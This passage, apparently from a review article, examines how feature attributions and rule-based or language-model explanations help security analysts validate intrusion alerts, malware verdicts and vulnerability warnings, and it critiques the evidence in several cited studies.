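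| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | ipv6-no | 0.18 |
| Source-to-destination TTL | 254 | 0.14 |
| Source TCP window | 0 | 0.09 |

TTL, or "time to live", is a counter in each packet that every router reduces by one. The TCP window is the amount of data a machine is ready to receive. An analyst could understand all three rows and still not know that somebody was scanning the network.

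### The same traffic, two kinds of score

The scores also need careful reading, because LIME and SHAP scores mean different things. SHAP values sum to the difference between the detector's average output and its output for this flow, and the TTL of 254 contributes 0.14 to that sum. The table in the Norwegian study gives the sum as 8.2, presumably a typo for 0.82, since the detector's output ranges from 0 to 1. If so, the three features in the table account for half of the difference.

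On tabular data, LIME often gives a weight to a range of feature values instead of a single value. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) compares explanation methods on alerts from a university's SOC. For one alert, LIME gave a positive weight to the condition that the feature SignatureIDSimilarity was at most 0.01. The weight estimates how much the model's output would change, for similar alerts, if the condition no longer held. LIME weights need not add up as SHAP values do, so an analyst cannot compare a LIME weight of 0.14 with a SHAP value of 0.14. Neither number measures the probability or severity of an attack.

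Feature attributions are easy to misstate when putting them in an analyst's terms. Rastogi and colleagues include a sample screen for Tier 3 analysts about a phishing email, which lists the "feature attribution" as 92% confidence from the sender's domain and 86% from the attachment. LIME and SHAP don't produce a separate confidence for each feature. If these were SHAP values for a probability, other features would need large negative values to keep the total from exceeding 100%.

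SHAP and LIME can rank features as differently as they score them. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the same network's prediction for one malicious flow. Out of 39 features, SHAP ranked the flow's minimum TTL 10th and LIME ranked it 31st. Each method's rankings also changed when the researchers ran it twice with different random seeds. The two top-ten lists shared an average of 42% of their features for LIME and 53% for SHAP, compared with about 26% for lists drawn at random. An analyst who reopened an alert could therefore find that about half of the top reasons had changed.

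### From suspect packets to security terms

Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, present EXP-SEC, a system that turns a detector's feature scores into explanations for SOC analysts. It has three modules:

1. A forensic module isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alert.
2. An explanation module scores features and groups of features. The groups can overlap, and some count for more than others.
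3. A mapping module translates those scores, in several stages, into security terms.

The main comparison is with xNIDS, an earlier system that Wei, Li and colleagues designed for the same kind of detector and presented in *XNIDS*. The two systems address many of the same difficulties.

Many detectors judge each packet using earlier ones, so the packet that triggers an alarm may not be the one that matters. xNIDS therefore searches for a short stretch of recent traffic that the detector scores nearly the same as the full history. It doubles the number of earlier packets if the score differs by 0.01 or more, and halves it otherwise. It then tries leaving out one host or protocol at a time. The isolated traffic is useful even without feature scores because it shows an analyst which records to open.

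The second module deals with features that depend on one another. A packet can use TCP or UDP, two alternative ways of carrying data, but not both. LIME and SHAP usually alter features independently, so they may test the detector on packets that cannot exist. xNIDS puts related features into groups and fits a weighted sum to the detector's scores for altered traffic:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert y-g_\beta(z)\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\lambda\sum_q\sqrt{p_q}\,\lVert\beta_q\rVert_2+\alpha\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

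Here *y* holds the detector's scores for *n* altered samples *z*, and *g* is the weighted sum, with weights β. Group *q* has *p* features. The first penalty removes whole groups that contribute little, the second removes single features, and α sets the balance between them.

Wei and colleagues tested how well xNIDS identified the features that mattered to a detector called Kitsune. They neutralised the highest-ranked features and recorded how quickly the detector's accuracy fell. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.316 for xNIDS, 0.509 for LIME, 0.643 for SHAP and 0.830 for LEMNA. However, Shreekumar and colleagues found that xNIDS took about two hours to explain their test flows, compared with 40 seconds for LIME and five minutes for SHAP.

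In xNIDS, each feature can belong to only one group, which doesn't match how analysts reason. For example, the flag that requests a connection belongs with the other TCP settings, but it also belongs with the counts of unfinished connections that would reveal an attempt to overwhelm a server. EXP-SEC's overlapping groups allow for both. (Malware researchers also group features, by the part of a program they come from.)

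EXP-SEC beat xNIDS on measures that take groups and overlaps into account. The two performed about equally on the usual feature-level measures of accuracy, brevity and stability. As might be expected, the improvement is limited to what EXP-SEC was designed to add.

All these measures also concern features and groups, so they cannot be used to check whether the third module chose the right security term, which is the step that matters most to an analyst. Kumar and Thing demonstrate the finished format on one detector, but they mention no test with analysts in their summary of the evaluation. The argument that EXP-SEC is useful in a SOC is therefore based on its design.

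#### Straight to a firewall rule

xNIDS has a different final step, which turns the important features into a rule for blocking traffic. In the published example, these features are the TCP protocol, a connection request and the address 157.240.14.35. Most of the suspicious packets come from that one address and use one protocol, so xNIDS first proposes to drop the single connection. The network's operator has chosen "aggressive" blocking, so xNIDS changes this to dropping all traffic from the address for 600 seconds. It then writes the rule in the language of the organisation's firewall.

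This output directly supports remediation without naming an attack. But the analyst has less to validate, and an incorrect explanation could cut off a harmless machine. Wei and colleagues limit the damage with a list of critical services that the rules cannot block and a more cautious setting that blocks only individual connections.

### Alerts that come from rules

Another approach makes the security terms part of the detector, as the melanoma concept models did. *DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with written rules. In a SYN flood, for example, an attacker sends a server many connection requests and never completes them, so a rule for this attack can require a high rate of requests and many incomplete connections.

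Each rule has one of three roles. A "sufficient" rule is precise enough to identify an attack by itself, a "helper" rule can only support other evidence, and a "disqualifier" counts against a particular attack. DeepWeave offers several policies for combining the rules with the network. Under the policy called Guarded, evidence for attack *c* requires

$$C_c = N^c \land (S^c \lor H^c)$$

where *N* is the network's evidence, *S* is a sufficient rule and *H* is a helper rule. The network has to recognise the attack, and at least one rule for the same attack has to agree.

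The explanation is a record of this reasoning, which Saad and colleagues call a proof. It lists the rules involved, their roles, the measured values and the thresholds. In an invented example, a rule's threshold is 200 requests per second and the flow had 900. The analyst can look up the request rate and the incomplete connections in the traffic records. If both are correct, the analyst can limit the rate of new connections to the server.

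The detector used these rules to reach its decision, so the proof is faithful in a way that EXP-SEC's translation may not be. However, the network's own contribution remains opaque, and some alerts have no supporting rule. Under the Deferred policy, for instance, DeepWeave uses the rules only when the network is uncertain, so an analyst would not have the evidence needed to catch a mistake the network made confidently.

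The rules also improved detection when labelled attacks were scarce. With 50 labelled packets for each type of attack, the average F1 score rose from 0.632 for the network alone to 0.924. The share of harmless packets that raised an alarm fell from 7.5% to 0.8%. That reduction could help an overloaded SOC more than any explanation would.

Rules can also describe normal traffic instead of attacks. *IDSForge* (2026) learns a set of rules for each server from harmless flows and flags any flow that matches none of them. The explanation is the set of conditions that the flow broke in the nearest rule. This is also faithful to the detector, but it describes only how the traffic was unusual, so the analyst still has to work out whether it was an attack.

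### What analysts asked for

The ten Norwegian participants found the signature-based alert detailed and easy to understand, unsurprisingly, since most were used to such alerts. They expected neither kind of alert to be faster to analyse than the other, and thought the machine-learning alert required more skill. But some valued its unfamiliar features. One said that SHAP and LIME showed "values (features) I never would have thought of checking" and would speed up the work.

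Many participants wanted to understand the model better than SHAP and LIME allowed, although Eriksson and Grov had expected analysts to want the machine learning hidden. They also wanted to know how accurate the detector had been in the past, which would help them decide how much to trust it. Above all, they wanted alerts they could act on, with the suspected technique in the title and information about the affected machines, the position of the sensors and earlier alerts of the same type.

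Rastogi and colleagues found similar preferences in a larger study, with 248 survey responses and 24 interviews. The interviewees were nine Tier 1, eleven Tier 2 and four Tier 3 analysts. Analysts wanted a short summary, known signs of compromise and recommended next steps. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature charts during live work. They also wanted to see how separate alerts fitted together, because an attack usually produces several.

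Some existing tools address parts of this problem. *SoK* (2022) describes graphs that reconstruct attackers' strategies from many alerts, so an analyst can choose an attack to investigate instead of a single alert. *eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) adds threat intelligence and other context to a flagged flow before a language model explains it.

#### Accepting lower accuracy

Participants in the larger study would also accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and was supported by evidence. One said extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong.

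Eriksson and Grov argue that a detector with more false alarms may be preferable if its alerts are easier to analyse. Suppose one detector raises 100 false alarms that take ten minutes each to dismiss, while another raises 150 that take four minutes each. Analysts would spend 1,000 minutes dismissing the first detector's false alarms and 600 dismissing the second's.

But the argument works only if the explanation makes mistakes easier to spot, and neither study measured that. Context can also make a false alarm more convincing. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of an explanation that a user has never accessed a certain resource at that hour. An innocent employee working late would fit this explanation as well as an attacker would, and the "password guessing" label has the same problem.

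Learning from experience is also harder than the participant suggested. If an explanation makes a harmless event look like an attack, the analyst will usually discover the mistake while investigating. But analysts close an alert when the explanation makes an attack look harmless, and they may never find out. They therefore learn much less about this second kind of error, which is more dangerous.

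#### The CORTEX proposal

Rastogi and colleagues use their findings to propose CORTEX, a design that adapts explanations to the analyst's tier and the alert's urgency. For the phishing email, a Tier 1 analyst would see a threat score, a one-sentence summary and an instruction to isolate the device. A Tier 2 analyst would also see a timeline and the importance of the affected machine. Only Tier 3 analysts would see feature attributions.

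The design fits what many analysts said they wanted, but there is little evidence that it works. In a simulated SOC where analysts handled ten alerts, CORTEX cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. The paper does not report how many analysts took part or how often they made the right decision. Trust that matches the model's confidence may also be poorly calibrated, because a model can be confident and wrong.

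Rastogi and colleagues base the design on the argument that trust rises with moderate detail and falls when there is too much, but their 20 published examples do not show the fall. The researchers assigned trust scores to interview statements, and the average score in these examples rises from 4.75 out of 10 for simple explanations to 6.5 for medium ones and 8.3 for complex ones. However, the examples are a selection, and some of the complex explanations were praised for their recommended actions.

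One of CORTEX's sample explanations also shows how security terms can be misapplied. The log contains a failed password, a switch to the administrator account and an outgoing connection. The explanation connects these into a sequence of password guessing, rising privileges and possible data theft. It then assigns the code for the Windows command shell from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, but the commands in the log are from Linux. An experienced analyst would probably notice the error, but a junior analyst, whom such labels help most, might start looking in the wrong place.

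### What a raw feature name can reveal

The strongest argument for keeping raw features visible comes from Shreekumar and colleagues, whose detector, XSEC, produces its own feature rankings. XSEC learns ten typical patterns for each class of traffic, and each pattern uses a fixed subset of the features. It classifies a flow by comparing it with all the patterns. The explanation combines the feature subsets of the best matches for the predicted class:

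$$w=\sum_{i\in I}s_i\,m_i$$

Here *I* is the set of best matches, *s* is the similarity to each pattern, and *m* is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the pattern uses.

In the researchers' examples, MIN_TTL, the lowest TTL in the flow, was among the top three features. Most harmless flows in the dataset had a value of 31, while malicious flows often had higher values, such as 254. Shreekumar and colleagues say this pattern is specific to the dataset and does not indicate malicious traffic in general.

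This is probably because of how the data were collected. The sending computer sets the initial TTL, often to 64, 128 or 255. A value of 254 would fit a machine that starts at 255 and is one router away, and 31 would fit one that starts at 32. So the detector may have learned to recognise the computers that generated the attacks instead of anything the attackers did.

Because of this reliance on TTL, XSEC flagged a harmless flow with a TTL of 254 as malicious and missed a malicious flow with a TTL of 31. The false alarm could happen constantly in an organisation whose ordinary computers send packets with an initial TTL of 255.

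Translating traffic features into attack terms could hide a detector's dependence on a quirk of its training data. Someone who sees "MIN_TTL = 254" at the top of alert after alert might notice the problem. If a mapping module instead described the value as "possible forged source address", the description would sound reasonable, because an unexpected TTL can be a real sign of forgery. The analyst would then investigate a forgery that never happened, and the developer might never learn about the quirk.

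Kumar and Thing (2024) write in *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that explanation tools can uncover correlations that come from unrelated artefacts in the data. A system like EXP-SEC could keep this benefit by showing the original features and values alongside its security terms.

However, a raw feature name helps only readers who can recognise what is wrong with the feature. The second feature in the Norwegian study's SHAP table was also a TTL of 254. That study used the UNSW-NB15 dataset, which Shreekumar and colleagues also cite, so the two detectors may have learned the same quirk. Eriksson and Grov do not report that any of the ten participants questioned the TTL value. Readers can mistake an unfamiliar feature for a new insight into an attack when it is an error in the detector.

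The ranking method also affects which features an analyst sees. LIME and SHAP ranked MIN_TTL between 8th and 31st for the two flows that XSEC classified correctly, so a display of the top five features would have omitted it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because LIME and SHAP were applied to a different model, which may have relied less on TTL. XSEC's rankings also describe how it classifies flows in general more than they explain an individual alert, because its feature subsets are the same for every flow. They are therefore better suited to checking the detector than to deciding whether one alert is real.

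Developers and Tier 3 analysts can do that checking before Tier 1 analysts see an alert. Saad and colleagues did something similar with DeepWeave. Software built the rules from traffic data, and the researchers then removed those tied to known quirks of the datasets, which they could do because each rule listed the features it used.

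## Malware: grouping program features into parts an analyst can inspect

Malware analysts often get scores for inputs that mean nothing individually, whereas an intrusion analyst can at least look up a flow's request rate or TTL. Malware analysts must determine what a suspicious program does, such as whether it steals passwords or encrypts files, because the response depends on the answer. They do this by reverse engineering, working out the program's behaviour from its compiled code. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 92 minutes for one sample, at a time when 3 million new samples appeared in two weeks.

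They list several kinds of input that malware detectors use:

| Detector | Input | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicus+ (PDF files) | Document statistics, such as the number of JavaScript markers | 135 features |
| Drebin+ (Android apps) | Hand-picked properties, such as the permissions an app requests | At least 545,000 features |
| DAMD (Android apps) | The sequence of opcodes, the basic operations in a program's instructions | Varies by app |
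| DR-VGG (Windows programs) | 18 statistics for each of 20,000 short blocks of code | 360,000 numbers |

Experts chose the features for the first two detectors, so an attribution such as "requests permission to send text messages" is readable. But these attributions are limited to patterns that experts already thought of, and they don't show where in the program to look. The other two detectors work from the code itself, so their scores can reveal new patterns but are much harder to read. He et al. applied LIME to one app that DAMD had classified as malware with 100% confidence. The app had 28,245 opcodes, and LIME highlighted ones scattered throughout the sequence. A single "move" or "add" is not malicious, so an analyst learns almost nothing from such a list.

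### LEMNA: letting neighbouring features act together

In an early attempt to adapt explanations to security software, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, kept LIME's basic procedure but changed the simple model in two ways. Leaving out a noise term, the new model is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,(\beta_k \cdot x), \qquad \text{with } \sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S \ \text{ for each } k$$

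The left side is a mixture regression. It combines *K* weighted sums, each with its own weights β and share π, whereas LIME fits only one. If the detector's behaviour bends sharply near the case, several lines can follow the bend where a single line would fit badly. LEMNA then takes the line that fits best around the case and ranks the features by that line's weights.

The condition on the right, called the fused lasso, limits the total difference between the weights of adjacent features. When *S* is small, neighbours get nearly equal weights and enter the explanation as a group. In Guo and colleagues' example of a negative product review, this would highlight the phrase "not worth the price" instead of the single word "not".

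They tested LEMNA on two tasks. In the first, a neural network had to find where each function (a block of code that does one job) begins in a string of bytes. In one case, LEMNA attributed a correct answer mostly to the byte 90 just before the function. This byte means "do nothing", and compilers often use it as padding between functions, so a reverse engineer would recognise the reason.

The second task was detecting malicious PDF files from the 135 document statistics. LEMNA's simpler model reproduced the detector's output with a typical error of 0.026, compared with 0.118 for LIME. Grouping neighbouring features probably contributed little to the lower error. Because the PDF features are relatively independent, Guo and colleagues set *S* to 10,000 for the PDF files, compared with 0.0001 for the bytes, which in practice switches the limit off for the PDF files. Unlike adjacent bytes, adjacent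 columns in a table may be next to each other by accident.

LEMNA has done less well in later comparisons. He and colleagues tested three detectors and found LEMNA's explanations less faithful than LIME's on two of them. One of the two was a recurrent network, a type of sequence model that LEMNA was designed to handle.

Even a faithful ranking would have given analysts only the original features. The review *SoK* compares the top ten features that eight attribution methods gave for a PDF detector with the same 135 features. The lists differed considerably. A malware expert with more than ten years' experience judged them for expert alignment, not faithfulness. The expert said they would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first, and would discard those that left out image positions. The discarded lists would have included the only two with counts of JavaScript,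 which the review considers a key sign of malicious PDFs.

### FINER: from instructions to functions

FINER, a framework by He and colleagues, gives explanations in terms of "intelligible components", parts of a program that an analyst can open and read. Security experts supply software that divides a program into these parts and state how many they are willing to inspect. For Android and Windows malware, the parts are functions, whose boundaries existing reverse-engineering tools can find.

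**Updating the classifier.** FINER first retrains the detector on altered copies of its training data. It uses the detector's own gradients to find the parts that matter most to each malware verdict, then creates three kinds of new sample:

| New training sample | Label |
|---|---|
| Malware with its most important parts replaced by code from harmless programs | Harmless |
| Malware with those parts kept and other code replaced | Malware |
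| A false alarm with either its important or its unimportant parts replaced | Harmless |

The first kind is risky because the gradients may miss the malicious function. The altered program is then still malware, and the detector learns to classify it as harmless.

**Combining attribution methods.** FINER uses six general methods: LIME, LEMNA, a Shapley method and three that need the network's internals. For the last three, it adds up the sizes of the feature scores *e* in each component *C*:

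$$a_i = \sum_{j \in C_i} |e_j|$$

The other three methods replace whole functions with harmless code and record how the detector's output changes, without scoring single instructions. They also need fewer computing resources as a result. The Shapley method ran out of memory on both malware detectors when scoring individual features, but it could score functions. FINER then averages the six rankings, giving more weight to methods that do better on the program being analyzed.

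**Measuring quality.** To decide which methods do better, FINER replaces the *k* highest-ranked components and measures the fall in the malware score:

$$D_k = f(x) - f(x_{\text{top } k \text{ replaced}})$$

A larger fall means the ranking found parts that mattered more to the detector.

#### Two functions, worked through

Suppose a gradient method gives these scores to the instructions in two functions. (The numbers are invented.)

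| | Instruction scores | Highest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0.20, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Function B | 0.09, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

An analyst using a ranking of instructions would read function A first, while one using a ranking of functions would start with B. If A only checks the date and B copies saved passwords, the second analyst would find the theft sooner. FINER supplies only an address and a total score for each function, so the analyst still has to read the code to learn what it does.

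Adding scores can also distort the ranking. A function with 500 instructions that score 0.001 each would total 0.50 and go to the top, although none of its instructions matters much. Because the formula ignores signs, an instruction that counted towards "harmless" would raise its function's rank as much as one that counted towards "malware".

The grouping rule substantially affects the results. He and colleagues also tried a simpler rule for the gradient methods, which picked the functions containing the most high-scoring features. On average, fewer than half of its choices matched FINER's. With the simpler rule, the fall in the malware score was about 55% smaller on Android and 31% smaller on Windows.

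#### Results on three detectors

| | Android malware | Windows malware | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in the dataset | 17,549 | 59,703 | 39,757 |
| Accuracy before and after updating | 98.3%, 98.4% | 88.8%, 90.4% | 91.8%, 92.0% |
| Components replaced | 25 functions | 25 functions | 10 tokens |
| Fall in score, one gradient method (Integrated Gradients), before and after updating | 0.130, 0.159 | 0.103, 0.187 | 0.395, 0.475 |
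| Fall in score after updating, all six methods simply added | 0.163 | 0.160 | 0.543 |
| Fall in score after updating, all six methods with FINER's weights | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.592 |

Updating the classifier did not reduce its accuracy, so any mislabelled training samples seem to have done little harm. However, some of the improvement in the explanations is to be expected, because the retraining rewards the detector for no longer classifying a program as malware once its important parts are removed, and the quality measure rewards nearly the same behaviour.

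The score drops for malware are also small. Replacing the top 25 functions of an Android app lowered its malware score by only 0.178. To lower the score by 0.5, He and colleagues had to replace about 1,000 functions in Android apps and 350 in Windows programs, far more than anybody would read. They estimate that FINER cuts analysts' workload by at least 37%, but they based this on the number of functions needed to lower the score by 0.1 (22 instead of 35 in one Android comparison) and did not time any analysts.

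None of the six attribution methods uses any knowledge of malware. The domain knowledge is in how program features are grouped into components, much as EXP-SEC's is partly in its groups of traffic features. A team can therefore add a better attribution method later without asking experts to redo the grouping. For vulnerable source code, each component is a single token, which the detector already used, so grouping adds nothing and the gains come from the updating and the weighting.

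#### Did it find the malicious functions?

An analyst needs to see enough of the malicious functions to understand the program, not every function that influenced the score. He and colleagues tested how well explanations pick out malicious functions, using 13 files from three well-known pieces of malware in which experts had marked those functions. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious function ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. The average AUC over the files was 0.90 for FINER, 0.78 for an earlier tool called DeepReflect, and 0.68 for Integrated Gradients on the original detector.

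One of the files steals Windows login data from memory. Experts had marked 13 of its 81 functions as malicious, and the two that FINER ranked highest decrypt and copy the data. An analyst who starts with those two soon learns that passwords have probably leaked and need changing, which the detector's verdict alone would not show.

The figures for another file, which has 107 functions and only one malicious function, are inconsistent. The paper reports a higher AUC for DeepReflect, but also reports that FINER ranked the malicious function 11th and DeepReflect ranked it 41st. With only one malicious function, the method that ranks it higher must have the higher AUC, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Correcting the error would not change the overall result much.

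Five experienced malware analysts also gave feedback, and all five thought highlighted functions would be more useful than highlighted opcodes. They then read the code of several samples, which had 71 functions on average, and chose between the explanations from FINER and DeepReflect. They preferred FINER's every time and rated it 4 out of 5 on average. They said it could save more than 70% of the manual work for some samples. They also wanted to see how the highlighted functions pass data and control to one another, since a list of separate functions does not show the order of an attack.

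The analysts gave these opinions about explanations they saw after doing the work themselves. Nobody tested whether analysts given the highlights understood a program faster or more accurately than analysts without them.

### Explanations that analysts rarely opened

The year before FINER appeared, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tried to measure analysts' behaviour. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, they added explanations to the tools of a working team of 11 security analysts, who had to decide whether an alert about a file, such as a PDF, pointed to a real threat that needed further action. The new display listed the ten features that most influenced the detector, with their SHAP scores.

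The researchers had hoped to run a controlled field experiment but ended up with a pilot deployment. Software recorded what the analysts did, so that nobody had to interrupt them. The analysts escalated 17 of the 2,834 alerts, and the researchers studied those 17.

| | Before the new display (36 days) | After (43 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 9 | 8 |
| Explanation opened | 2 (an older version) | 2 |
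| Analyst agreed with the detector | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 (the detector was uncertain about one) |

According to the paper's abstract, the explanations did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. But analysts opened only two explanations in each period, so the study could not have detected an improvement. It also recorded whether analysts agreed with the detector, not whether they were right. The time data are no more informative, because one of the four events stayed open for a day. Only one analyst answered the survey on trust and satisfaction.

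The low use still matters because it shows what analysts did under real conditions. Some of the reasons were practical, as the display was inside a collapsed menu in a separate program and several analysts missed the training. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues also found that checking the detector's reasoning was not part of the analysts' job. The analysts had the file itself and other tools they already trusted. The detector had called 11 of the 17 files benign, so other evidence had probably led to many of the escalations.

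Obscure vocabulary was probably part of the problem. One feature was called "pdf text keyword view", which could mean several things. Analysts wanted to know which part of a PDF had caused the verdict, but the display did not link its features to the document. This supports using explanations like FINER's, which point to something an analyst can open. But better units of explanation would not solve the problem of the separate program.

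Three people who maintain the organisation's detection models were more interested in the explanations, because their job is to find and correct the models' errors. They wanted the detector's confidence, definitions of the features and the evidence that triggered each one. Guo and colleagues had already used explanations to correct errors in their PDF detector. They retrained it on altered copies of files it had misclassified, changing the features that LEMNA identified as responsible for the errors. Missed malware fell from 28 files to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5, although they seem to have made the copies from the same test files they used to count these errors.

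### From a function's address to its purpose

Since FINER appeared, language models have made it possible to tell an analyst what a function does, as well as which function to inspect. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) presents TTPDetect, which reads functions in programs stripped of their original names and labels them with techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue. About 93% of its labels were correct, and it found about 94% of the techniques present. On recent malware, it recovered 85.7% of the techniques in experts' reports and added an average of 10.5 per program that the reports did not mention. An analyst would have to check whether the additions are mistakes or techniques the experts left out.

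*AsmRAG* (2026) describes a detector that bases its explanation on one function typical of a known malware family. The closest match would often be a routine that harmless programs share, so the detector looks for a function with many similar ones in the same family. An explanation might be that the function generates web domains in the way characteristic of the Dridex family and uses the same constants. An analyst can compare the function with the Dridex code.

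Such descriptions may explain little about why a detector flagged a program. In *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), a language model receives a record of the program's behaviour and the detector's verdict and confidence, then writes a report listing the three most suspicious signs and the likely ATT&CK techniques. The prompt restricts the model to observed behaviour, which should reduce invention. But the model does not receive the detector's reasons, so the report cannot reveal that the detector relied on a quirk of its training data. Because the model already has the verdict, it may also find suspicious signs in a harmless program. *LCC-LLM* (2026) warns more generally that language models can make claims about malware that the code does not support. A tool that labelled functions without receiving the verdict would provide a more independent check.

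Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose a way to compare a detector's reasons with known behaviour. People map features to documented techniques in advance. For each file, the software then compares the techniques *M* implied by the top-scoring features with the set *R* that a separate analysis of the file found:

$$C = \frac{2\,|M \cap R|}{|M| + |R|}$$

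If the features imply two techniques, the other analysis found four, and one is in both sets, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A file whose top features have no behavioural meaning gets the label "not interpretable" instead of a score. Alharbi and Syed say that agreement makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily correct. They plan to test whether the score separates right from wrong verdicts, as an analyst would need it to do.

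Evidence about analysts has grown more slowly than the tools. In *REx86* (2025), 63 students on a reverse-engineering course examined a malware sample written for the study. They used either a specialised language model or the general model it was built on, and rated how much the output helped them understand the program. The group was much larger than FINER's five analysts, but the participants were students and the study again relied on ratings. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) adds that studies often under-report what people contributed by writing prompts, checking output and overruling the model, which makes it hard to tell whether good results came from the tool or the analyst.

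## Vulnerable code: explanations that help developers confirm and fix a fault

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. Malware analysts have to work out what an unfamiliar program does, but a developer who gets a vulnerability warning can usually read the source code and has to change it. Researchers can therefore measure validation and remediation separately, by checking whether the developer correctly confirmed the fault and then running the repaired program to see whether the fault is gone.

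### A function that returns expired memory

This C function creates a random eight-letter code. It is adapted from an example in *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports* (Mamede, Campos and colleagues, 2025).

```c
1  char *make_code(void) {
2      char code[9];
3      for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
4          code[i] = 'A' + rand() % 26;
5      code[8] = '\0';
6      return code;
7  }
```

Line 2 reserves nine bytes on the stack, the part of memory that holds a function's temporary data. The program reclaims those bytes when the function finishes, but line 6 returns only their address. The next function call may overwrite them, so the caller may read nonsense or crash. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to run their own code.

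| Form of explanation | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted line | Line 6 |
| Vulnerability type | CWE-562, return of stack variable address |
| Short text | Line 6 returns the address of `code`, which expires when the function ends. |
| Long text | The short text, plus how the stack works, what could go wrong, how an attacker might exploit it and how to repair it |
| LIME or SHAP | `code` +0.21, `return` +0.12, `rand` +0.09, `char` +0.04 (invented weights) |

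CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the types of flaw found in software.

The usual fix is to change line 2 to allocate the array with `malloc`, so its memory stays reserved until the program releases it. The highlighted line therefore shows the developer where to check the fault but not where to fix it. The short text helps with both because it names the array that expires.

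The token weights help least. The word `code` appears on four lines, and a detector that only counts words gives it the same weight on each. No single token is dangerous, because the fault comes from reserving temporary memory on one line and returning its address on another.

### What 99 practitioners preferred and what worked

Al Debeyan, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *How vulnerability explanations help software practitioners confirm and fix code vulnerabilities*, gave 99 practitioners a series of coding exercises with four forms of explanation: vulnerable lines, vulnerability type, short text and long text. All four made participants better at confirming and fixing vulnerabilities. Participants said they preferred long text, but they did best on both tasks with short text.

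The finding about preferences is less certain than the finding about what worked. *Towards robust software vulnerability detection* (Debeyan and Hall, 2025), a doctoral thesis that appears to describe the same survey, also reports that practitioners did better with short text, but it reports that they preferred short text as well.

The abstract describes the confirmation task as recognising true positives, which are flags on code that is vulnerable. It mentions no false alarms or incorrect explanations. If every flag was correct, a participant who agreed with all of them would have had a perfect confirmation score. The improvement would then show that explanations make developers more willing to accept a correct warning, but not that they help developers reject a wrong one. The result for fixing would be more informative, because developers cannot repair code just by agreeing with a warning,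 but it too would apply only to correct explanations.

Participants also said they would accept modest drops in precision and recall for richer explanations, much as security analysts did. Good explanations may make up for lower precision by helping developers dismiss false alarms faster, but they cannot make up for lower recall because the tool provides no explanation for flaws it misses.

### Explanations that miss the faulty line

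Generic methods could still be useful if they reliably highlighted the right lines. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ten explainers, including LIME, SHAP and a version of Grad-CAM, on seven neural detectors. They used only vulnerabilities that the detectors had correctly flagged.

Their fidelity measure, much like FINER's for malware, was the fall in the detector's score after they altered the highest-ranked tokens. They also measured coverage:

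$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|E \cap V|}{|V|}$$

Here *E* is the set of tokens the explainer selected and *V* is the set of tokens in the lines that matter. The researchers calculated coverage once for the lines that trigger a fault and once for the lines that a fix changes, which can differ. In one example, a program copies 99 bytes out of a 50-byte buffer. The copying line triggers the fault, but the fix changes the earlier lines that set the buffer's size.

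These are the results for a detector called SySeVR on a collection of mostly artificial test programs, with seven tokens selected per program:

| Explainer | Fidelity | Coverage of the lines to fix |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Random selection | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Best possible | – | 0.86 |

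Of the five methods, LIME was the best at finding tokens that mattered to the detector (fidelity), but it was only slightly better than chance at finding the lines to fix (coverage). DeepLift had the lowest fidelity and the highest coverage. On code from real projects, LIME's coverage was 0.03 out of a possible 0.28, the same as random selection.

Developers fixed a vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, by changing one line to subtract 1 more from a length. A detector correctly flagged the vulnerable function, but five explainers all missed that line and gave conflicting explanations.

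Either the explainer or the detector can cause low coverage. LIME's high fidelity suggests that the detector often relied on the tokens LIME selected, even though they had little to do with the fault. Another experiment supports this. The researchers repaired some of the vulnerable programs by hand, and the detectors still flagged many of the repaired versions. The detectors raised fewer false alarms on the patched versions that came with the dataset, so they had apparently learned what familiar fixes look like rather than what makes code vulnerable.

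An explanation that highlights irrelevant code may be faithful, meaning that it accurately shows what the detector relied on. Such an explanation is useful to whoever maintains the detector. Debeyan and Hall used attributions to find two biases in a widely used dataset, and their corrections raised a leading detector's F-measure from 92% to 97%. But an explanation that highlights irrelevant code points a developer to the wrong line to repair, whether or not it is faithful.

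### A counterfactual as a suggested repair

For hospital patients, a counterfactual described a less sick person's chart, but changing the numbers on a chart does not make a patient less sick. A developer can change code directly, so a version of the code that the detector would not have flagged is also a suggested repair.

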